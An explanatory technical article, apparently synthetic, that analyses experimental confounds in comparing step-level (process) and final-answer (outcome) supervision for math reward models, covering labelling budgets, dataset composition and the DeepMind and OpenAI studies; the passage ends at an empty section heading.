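# Experimental confounds in comparing step-level and final-answer supervision

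## What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Language models solve mathematics problems by writing solutions, each a series of reasoning steps that ends in a final answer. To train such a model, or to sort its good solutions from its bad ones, developers need labels for right and wrong. Step-level supervision, which many papers call process supervision, uses training labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect. Final-answer supervision, or outcome supervision, uses labels that mark only the final answer.

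*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., DeepMind, 2022) found that step-level and final-answer supervision led to similar rates of wrong final answers. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) found a clear advantage for step-level supervision. The two studies used different models, data and test problems, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

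### One problem, two sets of labels

Suppose a model is given this word problem. A shop buys 6 crates of apples for $30 in all, with 20 apples in each crate. It throws away 12 bruised apples, packs the rest in bags of 9 and sells every bag for $4. How much profit does it make? The right answer is $18, but the model writes the following solution, with a multiplication error in the fourth step.

| Step | The model's working | Step label | Final-answer label |
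|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 20 = 120 apples | correct | |
| 2 | 120 − 12 = 108 good apples | correct | |
| 3 | 108 ÷ 9 = 12 bags | correct | |
| 4 | 12 × 4 = 46 dollars | incorrect | |
| 5 | 46 − 30 = 16 dollars | incorrect, or no label | incorrect |

Research teams differ in how they label a step that does correct arithmetic on a wrong number from an earlier step. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake and counted every step from there on as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first incorrect step and left the rest unlabelled. Under either convention, the step labels show where the error is, while the final-answer label shows only that there is one.

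If the model makes a second mistake and writes 46 − 30 = 18, the final answer is right, so the final-answer label changes to "correct" while the label on step 4 stays the same. A solution that reaches the correct final answer through incorrect reasoning is called a false positive. For example, one model that Uesato and colleagues trained reached the right number of face masks for a two-day period using the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". The trace error rate is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step.

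Lightman and colleagues point out that step-level and final-answer labels carry the same information for a flawless solution. Any advantage for step labels must therefore come from flawed solutions, where they can locate the mistake or identify a false positive.

### From labels to a measured result

Most of the published comparisons involve two models, a generator that writes solutions and a reward model that scores them. Developers build the reward model by further training a pretrained language model, called the backbone, on labelled solutions. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set the pattern for final-answer labels in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a "verifier" to predict the mark.

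Researchers now call that an outcome reward model (ORM), since it learns from one label per solution. A process reward model (PRM) learns from one label per step. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, boils the pair down to two questions, "Does this answer end up correct?" for the ORM and "Are the reasoning steps sound?" for the PRM. He also warns that authors have used "ORM" in several senses. The training objective is nearly the same for both. When the model predicts a probability p that something is correct and the label is y (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect), the loss is

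−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

Training for the usual ORM applies the solution's single label to every token, or small unit of text. In the apple example, the ORM learns to output a low probability even over the first three steps, which are correct. The PRM learns to output a high probability for those three steps and a low one for the fourth.

Developers use a trained reward model for either reranking or reinforcement learning. In reranking, they leave the generator unchanged, sample several solutions to a problem and use the reward model to select among them. Keeping the highest-scored of N samples is called best-of-N. The usual baseline is majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer among the samples and needs no reward model. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the generator's solutions, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring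 solutions more likely. A direct check of the answer or the steps can replace the reward model as the source of the score.

Studies in this literature repeatedly use two collections of problems, GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K, released by Cobbe and colleagues, holds about 8,500 grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) reports that 994 of the 1,319 problems in its test set have reference solutions of four steps or fewer, so the apple problem, with five, is longer than most. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder collection of 12,500 high-school competition problems across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. A program can check the final answers in both collections, so final-answer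 labels take almost no effort to produce.

With these parts in place, the quantity at issue has a simple definition. Let M be a stated performance measure and c everything else about the experiment. The effect of step-level supervision is

Δ = M(step labels, c) − M(final-answer labels, c),

with the same c in both terms. (If M is an error rate, a negative Δ favours step labels.)

A comparison has to state its measure, because Δ can be near zero on one measure and large on another. Uesato and colleagues compared a generator that learned only from final-answer correctness with one that learned to imitate human worked solutions. Final-answer error was 23.5% for the first and 22.3% for the second, but trace error was 19.8% against 11.4%. *SPRM* (2026) retrained several reward models on one backbone and one fixed set of 20,000 solutions. Rollout labels, which are automatic step labels based on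 how often continuations from a step reach the correct answer, beat copied final-answer labels by 5.4 points. This comparison controls well for backbone and solutions, but it was scored on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step. A reward model trained only on whole-solution labels starts that task at a disadvantage, so the 5.4 points should not be read as a gain in choosing right answers.

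The c in the formula covers a whole chain of work:

problems → generator → sampled solutions → labels → reward-model training → use → test set

Only the kind of label should change. In practice something else can change at every link.

| Link | What else can differ |
|---|---|
| Problems | Number, difficulty and source of the training problems |
| Generator | Which model writes the solutions, and how often it is right |
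| Sampled solutions | How many per problem; a random draw or a selection; the share of wrong ones |
| Labels | Number, cost and source: people, a stronger model or rollouts |
| Reward-model training | Backbone and training settings |
| Use | Reranking or reinforcement learning; the rule that turns step scores into one score |
| Test set | Difficulty of the problems; contamination, meaning test problems or their answers in a model's training data |

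Changing the kind of label tends to change other things too. Palandye and colleagues trained a small generator on GSM8K by reinforcement learning and held the training settings constant. Rewarding steps gave 63.73% accuracy, and rewarding final answers gave 53.75%. But their step reward matched each calculation against the worked solution that comes with the dataset, so one arm drew on complete human solutions and the other on a single number per problem. The ten-point difference therefore combines the effect of rewarding steps with the effect of using more human-written information.

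A PRM produces several scores per solution and needs an aggregation rule, such as the product or the minimum, to combine them into one. An ORM conventionally supplies a single score, at its last token, so it has no corresponding rule to hold fixed. Researchers can at most report the PRM's results under several rules.

The two arms of a single study normally share a test set, so it can't favour one arm the way a better backbone can. But different studies can use different test sets, which confounds comparisons between them. For example, the DeepMind team tested on GSM8K and the OpenAI team on MATH.

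### Confounds, random error and limited generality

A confound is a difference between the compared arms, other than the kind of supervision, that affects the result. *How to Ask the Right Question and Find the Right Answer*, a guide to clinical research for kidney specialists, describes confounding as "a mixing or confusion of effects". A confound can create an apparent advantage or hide a real one. Suppose the kind of label makes no difference, but the PRM has a stronger backbone that adds four points of accuracy. Step labels will then appear four points better in the published table. If step labels really do add four points, but the ORM trains on ten times as many solutions and gains four points from that, the table will show a tie.

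More test problems would not fix either mistake. *Principles and framework for assessing the risk of bias* (Frampton, Whaley and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes systematic error, a consistent deviation caused by a study's design, from random error, which scatters results around the true value. Confidence intervals measure only random error. With a hundred thousand test problems, the first imaginary study would still report the wrong number, four points, with a very narrow confidence interval.

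Random error is a real problem in this field all the same, because the test sets are small. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes the luck of which questions ended up in the test from the luck of which answer the model happened to generate. He gives a rule of thumb that covers both. For two models that each answer the same N questions once, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is roughly

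√(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the accuracy. Lightman and colleagues tested on 500 MATH problems. At 75% accuracy the formula gives 1.9 percentage points, so a gap needs to reach about 3.8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the conventional 5% level. For the 1,319 problems of GSM8K at 85% accuracy the threshold is about 1.9 points.

The gap in DeepMind's closest comparison, 14.8% final-answer error with an ORM and 14.1% with a PRM, falls well inside that range. By this rough measure, the result is compatible with anything from a PRM advantage of two and a half points to a PRM deficit of one, so it is fair to call the two error rates "similar" but not "equal". The rule may be too strict here, since two reward models choosing among the same sampled solutions will often pick the same answer, which reduces the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends working from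 the question-by-question differences between the two models, which would show whether the rule is too strict for a given pair.

A comparison can be precise and free of confounds and still hold only for the conditions in which the researchers ran it. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained ORMs and PRMs under a common protocol. The PRM did better overall in mathematics, but the two performed about equally on a benchmark of 14 domains that extends well beyond mathematics. Both results can be correct. However, the mathematics PRM learned from human step labels and the multi-domain PRM from labels written by a language model, and the generators and backbones also changed. The comparison between the two results is therefore confounded, and the difference can't be attributed to subject matter alone.

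### Three ways to make the arms equal

No single experimental design settles the question, because "the same amount of training data" has at least three reasonable meanings, and each requires a different experiment.

Suppose a team has 1,000 solutions of five steps each. It could give both arms the same solutions, one with step labels and the other with final-answer labels. This design shows whether labelling the steps of existing solutions is worthwhile, but it gives the step arm up to five times as many labels. If the team instead gives each arm 5,000 labels, the ORM trains on 5,000 different solutions and the PRM still trains on 1,000. The ORM's more varied data could shrink or reverse any advantage step labels had in the first design.

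The third option is to hold cost equal, which is probably what a developer with a budget cares about most. The result then depends on prices. If a person charges $2 to label the steps of one solution and a program checks a final answer for a tenth of a cent, $2,000 buys step labels for 1,000 solutions or final-answer labels for two million. This excludes the cost of generating the solutions, which would not be trivial for two million.

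Those prices assume an answer key. Without one, somebody has to read the solution to find out whether it is right, and Lightman and colleagues argue that this amounts to looking for its first mistake. The two kinds of label then cost about the same, so equal budgets buy about the same number of labeled solutions. The two methods could therefore rank one way on competition problems with known answers and the other way on work that no program can grade, with no change in how well either reward model learns.

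*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) documents model architectures whose ranking reverses when cost is measured differently, such as by processing speed instead of number of parameters. It concludes that "no single cost indicator is sufficient". Similarly, a claim that one kind of supervision is more efficient has no definite meaning until the researcher states what both arms had in equal amounts.

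## Unequal labelling budgets

DeepMind and OpenAI drew opposite conclusions from the same experiment about which kind of supervision needs less labelling. Uesato and colleagues, who ran it at DeepMind, reported that final-answer supervision reached similar error rates "with less label supervision". Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI summarised the result the following year and wrote that step-level supervision had got there "with less data". Both statements are defensible because the two teams were counting different things. The DeepMind team was counting the text that people supply for each training question, which is one to four tokens for a final answer and hundreds for a worked solution. The OpenAI team was presumably counting labelled solutions, and DeepMind's PRM had far fewer of those than its ORM.

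Researchers can measure a labelling budget in at least six units, and two arms that are equal in one unit can differ a hundredfold in another. Solutions and labels are the easiest to count, and most papers report one or the other. Information, measured in bits, accounts for some labels being easier to guess than others. Human time includes screening and checking the labellers as well as reading the solutions. Compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs) or generated tokens, matters most when a model makes the labels. Money combines human time and compute at current prices.

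### Bits per label

If a share p of solutions is wrong, a final-answer label carries on average

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

That is 1 bit when half the solutions are wrong, and less as the verdict becomes easier to guess. Now suppose an annotator marks the first wrong step in solutions of n steps, and the first error is equally likely to fall on any of them. The mark carries

h(p) + p log₂ n bits,

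because it settles whether the solution is wrong and, in a share p of cases, also picks one step out of n. (The formula ignores false positives.) Ten-step solutions give these figures:

| Share of solutions wrong | Final-answer label (bits) | First-error label (bits) | Ratio | Steps marked per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.7 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.66 | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 3.46 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
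| 99% | 0.08 | 3.37 | 42 | 5.5 |

The ratio rises with problem difficulty. When nine solutions in ten are wrong, the label "wrong" carries only 0.15 bits, and the position of the mistake adds another 3.3 bits. Lightman and colleagues also note that most solutions to hard problems contain an error, so a negative final-answer label adds little. Even if two studies label the same number of solutions, one using problems the generator usually solves could therefore find almost no benefit from step labels, while one using hard problems could find a large benefit.

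The last column shows why equal numbers of labels don't provide equal information. When half the solutions are wrong, an annotator who stops at the first error marks an average of 7.75 steps per solution. If both arms get the same number of labels, the ORM gets 7.75 solutions for each one the PRM gets, and 7.75 bits to the PRM's 2.66. When 90% are wrong, the ORM gets about six solutions for each one the PRM gets, which provide 2.8 bits to the PRM's 3.46. Matching on labels therefore favours the ORM on moderate problems and the PRM on hard ones.

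A team with an answer key can compensate for the low value of negative labels by sampling many solutions, keeping all the correct ones and discarding most of the wrong ones until the two are balanced. Each final-answer label then carries about one bit again. If 10% of solutions are correct, the team has to generate five samples for every solution it keeps, so the more informative labels require more compute.

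The number of bits in a label only limits how much a model can learn from it. Theorists have also tried to estimate how many training examples each kind of supervision needs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a ratio of about n/ln n in favour of step labels, which is 6.7 for a 20-step solution and 21.7 for 100 steps. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that in reinforcement learning, given training data with good enough coverage, final-answer supervision is statistically no harder "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps. The two results are compatible, because n/ln n is smaller than n and so falls within a polynomial factor. That factor still matters to anyone with a budget. A sevenfold saving in examples decides the choice if the two kinds of label cost the same, but is far too small to matter if step labels cost 2,000 times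 as much, as in the earlier example of a $2 reading and a tenth-of-a-cent check.

### DeepMind's two reward models

For their ORM, Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 solutions to each of 7,118 training problems and had a program compare the final answers with the answer key. For their PRM, they paid people to mark three solutions per problem, using only problems where the generator's majority answer was wrong. After quality checks, they had 1,560 solutions to 530 problems.

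| Unit | PRM's step labels | ORM's final-answer labels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 1,560 | about 683,000 | 1 : 438 |
| Labels | 9,856 | about 683,000 | 1 : 69 |
| Information, at most | about 4,500 bits | about 683,000 bits | 1 : 150 |
| Human time | a reading of every solution | none, given the answer key | |

The information row gives a rough upper bound for both arms. The marked solutions average 6.3 steps, so a first-error label can provide at most about 2.9 bits, while a final-answer label can provide at most 1 bit. The true ORM figure is lower because 96 solutions to the same problem repeat much of each other.

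The PRM had slightly lower final-answer error in reranking than the ORM, 14.1% against 14.8%, despite the much smaller number of step labels. The training procedure explains much of this. Because the human dataset was so small, the team started the PRM from the finished ORM and continued training at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of the usual one. The PRM was therefore trained on all 683,000 final-answer labels and then on 9,856 step labels. The 0.7-point gap estimates what a few step labels add to a reward model that has already learned from final answers. It can't show how step labels perform in place of final-answer labels, though readers usually interpret it that way.

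The differences between the arms push in several directions:

- The inherited training favours the PRM, which starts level with the ORM and adds to it.
- The small dataset and the low learning rate keep the PRM close to its starting point, so they push the result towards a tie whatever the value of step labels.
- Choosing problems that the generator gets wrong favours the PRM, since step labels carry most information on wrong solutions.
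- The annotators had the dataset's reference solution in front of them. That probably made their marks quicker and more accurate, which also favours the PRM.

These effects can't be separated using the published numbers. Continuing to train the ORM at the same low rate on the same 1,560 solutions, using their final-answer labels, would have been an easy and very helpful control. Any remaining gap would then have been due to the step labels, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

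Another finding in the paper suggests that the step labels could add little. The ORM's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognise a correct step than to work out the answer, so a model trained on final answers learns to check steps anyway. They warn that this may be true only of the kind of problem they used. If their explanation is right for grade-school arithmetic, the near-tie is partly due to the nature of those problems and partly due to the experiment's design.

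The gap also changes sign. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, which neither reward model had trained on, the PRM had 67.7% error and the ORM 65.4%. This 2.3-point difference could be due to chance, since it is below the roughly 3.7 points that the earlier rule of thumb requires for that many problems.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the two laboratories to scale. Their curves suggest that a little step-level supervision and a lot of final-answer supervision give similar performance, and they interpret DeepMind's result as an example of this. The explanation is plausible, but it treats DeepMind's PRM as the product of a little step-level supervision alone, when that PRM also had the large final-answer budget.

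### The price of reading a solution

OpenAI argues for comparing step-level and final-answer supervision on equal numbers of solutions, on the grounds that judging a solution without an answer key amounts to looking for its first mistake. Suppose solutions have ten steps, half of them are wrong, and the first mistake in a wrong solution is equally likely to fall at any step. A labeller who stops at the first mistake then reads 7.75 steps on average for either type of label, but the step-level label provides 2.66 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for the final-answer label.

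This depends on labellers stopping at the first mistake, a practice OpenAI adopted only after trying a more laborious method. In the first phase of data collection, labellers judged several alternative continuations at each step and spent much of their time on long, repetitive solutions. That phase produced only about 5% of the final dataset.

The argument doesn't apply to MATH itself, which has an answer key. The OpenAI team used the key to mark 100 solutions per problem by program for the large ORM, while people read 75,000 solutions for the large PRM. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the argument for more complex domains, where they expect final answers to be harder to check.

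Final-answer labels can cost less than step-level labels even without a ready-made answer key, because a person can solve the problem once and then mark every sampled solution by comparing final answers. For 100 solutions, solving the problem carefully once costs far less than reading every solution. The two kinds of label can cost the same only if the output cannot be marked by comparison, as with a proof, or if the team labels only one or two solutions per problem.

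There is little evidence on how well people label steps without a reference answer. OpenAI's labellers saw the correct final answer, and DeepMind's saw both the answer and a worked solution. DeepMind's annotators agreed 92% of the time on the first wrong step in the training data. When they judged solutions that had reached the correct final answer, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was sound, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.34. The team's explanation is that a wrong final answer usually comes with a fairly clear-cut mistake, while errors behind a right answer are subtler. Labellers without an answer key wouldn't know which kind of solution they were judging. The two main sets of human step labels therefore don't test the argument in the conditions it was meant for.

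Human labelling also involves work that isn't reflected in the size of the training set. DeepMind screened 91 candidate annotators and accepted 21, a step that isn't needed when a program checks final answers by comparing two numbers. It also had a fifth of the training problems labelled twice, then discarded 21% of the labels. OpenAI collected 1,085,590 step labels and trained on roughly 800,000.

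One OpenAI experiment comes close to comparing step-level and whole-solution labels for the same amount of reading. The team used its large PRM in place of a human reader to label solutions for smaller reward models, once step by step and once with a verdict on the whole solution. A third set of labels came from checking final answers. Step labels produced the best reward models at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. For tasks without an answer key, the right comparison is between step labels and whole-solution verdicts, and step labels were clearly better.

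A team with an answer key should read the same curves differently, comparing step labels on a few solutions with final-answer checks on many. Lightman and colleagues describe the two as about equal. The same experiment can therefore show either a clear win for step-level supervision or roughly a tie, depending on how much a final-answer label costs.

### Compute as the budget

Rollout labels replace the human reader with computation, and a lot of it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, describe a typical case: with ten steps and eight continuations from each, a team generates 80 extra pieces of text to label one solution. They call this 80 times the cost of a final-answer label, which is too high, since a continuation from a late step is short. If a continuation from step t has 10 − t steps left to write, the 80 together come to 360 steps, or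 36 times the original solution. That is close to what the team reports from its experiments, where the rollout method took 38.8 times as many FLOPs, counting both data collection and training. (The paper's abstract turns this into "less than 1/38 of the training data", but both methods used the same solutions and the saving was in compute.)

The cheaper method in that comparison is an unusual kind of ORM. Yuan and colleagues define the reward for a solution y as

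r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the solution, π_ref(y) is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. The probability of a text is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum, and each step's share of the sum can serve as a step score. The team trains on final-answer labels alone and gets step scores at no extra labelling cost. They call the result an implicit PRM, although its labels place it on the final-answer side.

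They trained it on about 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, and retrained a rollout-labelled PRM on the same data, following Math-Shepherd. Then they reranked solutions to 500 MATH problems from three generators, with 4, 16 and 64 samples per problem. In the table, CE is the loss given earlier for ordinary reward models, and DPO, NCA and KTO are losses from methods that train on preferences. The second column averages all nine combinations of generator and sample count, and the third covers best-of-64 only.

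| Reward model | Mean accuracy, all settings | Mean accuracy, best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM, DPO | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Implicit PRM, NCA | 49.4% | 51.6% |
| Implicit PRM, CE | 48.4% | 49.4% |
| PRM with rollout labels | 47.8% | 49.5% |
| Implicit PRM, KTO | 45.7% | 45.5% |

With solutions held equal, the result depends on the loss. The DPO version scores 2.6 points higher than rollout labels, the CE version is level with them, and the KTO version scores lower. The case for final-answer labels is much stronger with compute held equal. Yuan and colleagues report that implicit PRMs have the highest best-of-64 accuracy for the same total FLOPs.

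An ORM given the same compute as the rollout method might do better still. Each rollout, joined to the steps it continues, forms a complete solution, and a program has already checked its final answer. The rollout method reduces these solutions to a few step labels, but an ORM could train on all of them. Yuan and colleagues found that adding more solutions per problem generally improved their models, up to the maximum of eight they tried.

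This is the closest thing in the literature to an equal-budget test, but it doesn't isolate the effect of label type. The two arms also compute their rewards with different formulas, and the team did not train a conventional ORM on the same data. The log-ratio reward may account for the advantage, and a conventional ORM might have trailed.

The implicit PRM saves resources in training but needs more computation in use, because it runs two models to score each solution. The whole best-of-N procedure took 50% more processor time than with an ordinary reward model when the generator was small, and 10% more when the generator had 70 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues found that they could sometimes drop the reference model during scoring with little or no loss of accuracy.

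They also ran a version of DeepMind's experiment, apparently without intending to. They took an implicit PRM already trained on final answers and trained it further on step labels from rollouts, but accuracy did not improve. They caution that the rollout labels were noisy and that their training method may not have been the best. Still, this is a second case in which step labels added little or nothing to a reward model already trained on many final-answer labels.

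The controlled comparison in *SPRM* between rollout labels and copied final-answer labels also used unequal amounts of labelling compute, although both arms had the same solutions. The paper puts the compute for 32 rollouts at 393 trillion FLOPs per solution, compared with 12.3 trillion for a single pass of the model over the text. Copying a final-answer label to every step takes almost no compute.

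### Falling prices and mixed budgets

These multiples will become outdated, because step labelling is getting more efficient. *SAPO* (2026) describes a method that looks only for the first likely error and verifies it, using a third to a half of the compute and time needed to run rollouts at every step. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports 82% fewer generated tokens than rollout labelling and 65–73% less labelling time. If the same 82% reduction applied to the ten-step example above, the overhead would fall from 36 times the original solution to about six or seven.

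Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, had a strong model label only the solutions on which their PRM was uncertain, and matched the accuracy of labelling everything with half the labelling budget. They also estimated that labelling took more than 17 billion generated tokens for one leading PRM and more than 4 billion for another. Few papers on step labels report their labelling budgets so openly. But all three papers measure savings against other ways of making step labels, and none compares step-level with final-answer supervision on the same budget.

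An attempt to equalise data can fail if the datasets are counted in different units. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared PRMs trained on different step-label datasets, and drew 400,000 examples from each to keep the comparison fair. They count OpenAI's dataset as 800,000 samples, which is its number of labelled steps, from 75,000 solutions. They count Math-Shepherd's as 445,000, which must be whole solutions, since the *SPRM* team drew 220,000 complete solutions from it. If the samples follow those counts, the Math-Shepherd arm had roughly ten times as many solutions as the OpenAI arm. The labelling costs were also far from equal, because people labelled OpenAI's dataset and a program labelled Math-Shepherd's.

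A developer doesn't have to spend the whole budget on one kind of label. Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, work out the best split in a simplified linear model. A detailed label reports K separate scores with some noise, and a cheap label reports only a weighted average of them. When the weights are known, cheap labels are worth buying only if

(cost ratio) × (noise ratio) × (sum of squared weights) > K,

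where both ratios put the detailed label on top and noise is measured as variance. With ten equally weighted scores and equal noise, the cheap label has to be more than 100 times cheaper. At the earlier prices of $2 and a tenth of a cent it is 2,000 times cheaper, and the formulas then put about 1.8% of the budget into cheap labels. Out of $2,000, that buys some 36,000 cheap labels and 982 detailed ones, and it reduces prediction error by about 6% compared with buying detailed labels only. Even free cheap labels could not reduce it by more than 10%.

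Those figures shouldn't be applied directly to mathematics. One wrong step can ruin a solution, so correctness is not an average of step scores. More importantly, the model is designed to predict every individual score, which suits a developer who wants to locate errors. For a developer who only wants to pick right answers, the cheap label would deserve a much larger share of the money because it measures that goal directly.

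## Training sets of different size and composition

Two experimental arms can cost the same but train on very different solutions. Lightman and colleagues got the 78% accuracy in their abstract from a comparison in which the training sets differed in size, in how solutions were selected, and in the balance of correct and incorrect solutions. They also ran a comparison in which all arms trained on the same solutions.

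### OpenAI's large comparison

Both large reward models started from the base version of GPT-4 and chose among solutions from the same generator. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of the 500 test problems and the ORM for 72.4%, while majority voting scored 69.6%. The PRM's 5.8-point lead over the ORM exceeds the 3.8-point threshold from the earlier rule of thumb, but the ORM's 2.8-point lead over majority voting doesn't.

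The two training sets had little in common:

| | PRM | ORM |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | about 75,000 | about 1.2 million, if the team used the same 12,000 problems |
| Solutions per problem | about 6 on average | 100 |
| Selection | mostly convincing wrong answers | uniform random draw |
| Share ending in the right answer | about 14% | whatever the generator achieved |

A solution is "convincing" here if the team's current best process reward model (PRM) gives it a high score. In each of ten rounds, the team sampled new solutions, ranked them with this PRM, sent labellers the highest-scoring ones that had a wrong final answer, and then retrained the PRM on the new labels. Every solution selected this way contains at least one step that the PRM misjudged, so a human label on it is likely to provide useful training data.

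The ORM had far more data, while the PRM had data chosen to correct its own mistakes. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the sets are "not directly comparable" and describe each as their best attempt with that kind of supervision. The 5.8-point gap is between two complete training setups that differ in more than the kind of label.

The ORM's advantage in size also matters less than a factor of sixteen suggests. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained reward models on 11,000 questions from the OpenAI training set, varying both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. For a given total, more questions worked better than more solutions per question. With 55,000 solutions, for example, 5 solutions to each of 11,000 questions would be better than 40 to each of 1,375. If both OpenAI arms drew on the same problems, the ORM's extra data consisted entirely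 of more solutions to the same questions.

### Why the arms could not share the PRM's data

Training the ORM on the PRM's 75,000 solutions would have given both models the same solutions, but it would have been unfair to the ORM. Only 14.2% of the solutions in the human-labelled dataset end correctly, although 73.1% of the labelled steps are correct. The PRM would therefore receive mostly positive labels, while the ORM would receive overwhelmingly negative ones. An ORM could reach 86% accuracy by labelling every solution incorrect, and by the earlier formula each of its labels would carry only about 0.59 bits.

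The imbalance alone might do limited harm, because a reward model that lowers every solution's score by the same amount still ranks them in the same order. Selecting wrong solutions for being convincing is more dangerous. Suppose half of a generator's solutions are correct, and that 80% of the correct ones are tidily written, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. In a random sample, a tidy solution has a 67% chance of being correct and an untidy one has a 25% chance. Now suppose a team keeps only the tidy wrong solutions, because they are the convincing ones, and adds random correct solutions until these make up 14% of the set. A tidy solution in this set has a 12% chance of being correct, while every untidy solution is correct. An ORM trained on this set would learn to score untidy solutions higher, even though tidy solutions are more likely to be correct among those it will have to rank.

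Step labels partly protect against this because a tidy wrong solution usually has several tidy correct steps before its first mistake, and the PRM gets positive labels for those steps.

The OpenAI team also trained the ORM on a mixture of the PRM's training solutions and uniformly sampled ones, which did not improve it. This makes it less likely that the ORM performed worse only because it lacked hard examples. But the hard examples were incorrect solutions selected because the PRM rated them highly, and the ORM might have rated them lower.

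The balance of positive and negative labels can matter for PRMs too. *Athena* (2025), which trains PRMs for problems that include images, notes that correct steps outnumber errors in most step-labelled datasets, including OpenAI's. Repeating the examples with negative labels improved its results with little extra computation. A comparison that rebalances the data in only one arm therefore adds a further confound.

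Later researchers have often used a different existing dataset for each kind of label. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains its ORM on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions per problem, and its PRMs on either OpenAI's human labels or Math-Shepherd's automatic ones. The paper's proposed method uses the same data as the ORM, so comparing those two is reasonable, but the gap between the ORM and the PRMs may reflect the dataset as well as the label type. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise uses OpenAI's data for its step-level experiments and a different public dataset for its final-answer experiments. All methods within each setting share the same data, so readers can compare scores within a setting but shouldn't compare them across the two.

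### The matched experiment

Lightman and colleagues named two confounds in their large comparison, the mismatched training sets and the false positives in the ORM's labels. Separating these with human labellers would have been too expensive, so the team turned to the small-scale experiment mentioned earlier, with the large PRM as the labeller. It went as follows:

1. A small generator wrote between 1 and 200 solutions to each training problem. Its base model had used roughly 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.
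2. The team labelled each set of solutions in three ways. The large PRM marked the steps, the large PRM gave one verdict per solution, and a program checked the final answers.
3. The team trained small reward models on each labelled version and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.
4. Each reward model picked one of 500 solutions to every test problem, and the team graded the picks by their final answers.

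Step labels trained better models at every dataset size. In the largest sets, with 200 solutions per problem, models trained on the PRM's verdicts were also noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues plot the scores on an axis from 25% to 60% but don't print the values, so the direction of these gaps is easier to cite than their size.

The verdicts make it possible to split the total advantage into two parts:

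step labels − final-answer checks = (step labels − verdicts) + (verdicts − final-answer checks).

In the first comparison, the labeller and the solutions are the same, so the difference comes from learning where the mistake is. The second comparison changes the labeller but keeps one label per solution. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference there to false positives, which are solutions that a program marks as correct but whose errors a good PRM can catch.

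Lightman and colleagues consider the verdicts the more relevant baseline. They say that MATH arguably exaggerates the problem of false positives, and that the verdicts better represent fields where a wrong argument rarely ends in the right answer. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether locating errors helps. This baseline is less useful to a developer with an answer key, who couldn't get the verdicts without first building a strong PRM, which in this case took 75,000 human-labelled solutions. Lightman and colleagues leave the choice of baseline to the reader, and a report of their result should say which one it uses.

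The three seeds show how much the results vary between training runs, but not how much they depend on the test questions, because all the models were tested on the same 500. At 50% accuracy, the rule of thumb requires a gap of about 4.4 points. Using the same questions also weakens the evidence from the consistent ranking across dataset sizes, because questions that happened to suit PRMs would favour them at every size.

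According to the paper, "the choice of supervision is the only difference" between the three series. That is true of the solutions, but several differences remained in how the reward models learned and in how the team used them:

- The PRMs trained for two passes over the data, or epochs, and the ORMs for one.
- The ORMs learned to predict their label at every token. The PRMs made one prediction at the end of each step.
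- The PRMs learned from steps up to the first mistake, while the ORMs also trained on everything after it.
- The ORM's score was its prediction at the last token, while the PRM's was a product of step probabilities.
- Each solution gave the PRM several labels and the ORM one.

The last of these follows from holding solutions equal, and the target positions are partly inherent in the two methods, but the number of epochs is not inherent in either. A second epoch would probably help most with very small datasets, where an extra advantage for step labels would be easiest to mistake for data efficiency. Lightman and colleagues say that ORM performance was not sensitive to "most other hyperparameters", but they had already listed the single epoch among their deliberate choices, so the statement doesn't cover the number of epochs. Training the ORMs for two epochs would have been an easy way to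 check this.

Even with these gaps, this experiment is much better evidence about label type than the 5.8-point result. All three series used the same solutions, none used active selection, and step labels still performed better.

### What selecting convincing mistakes adds

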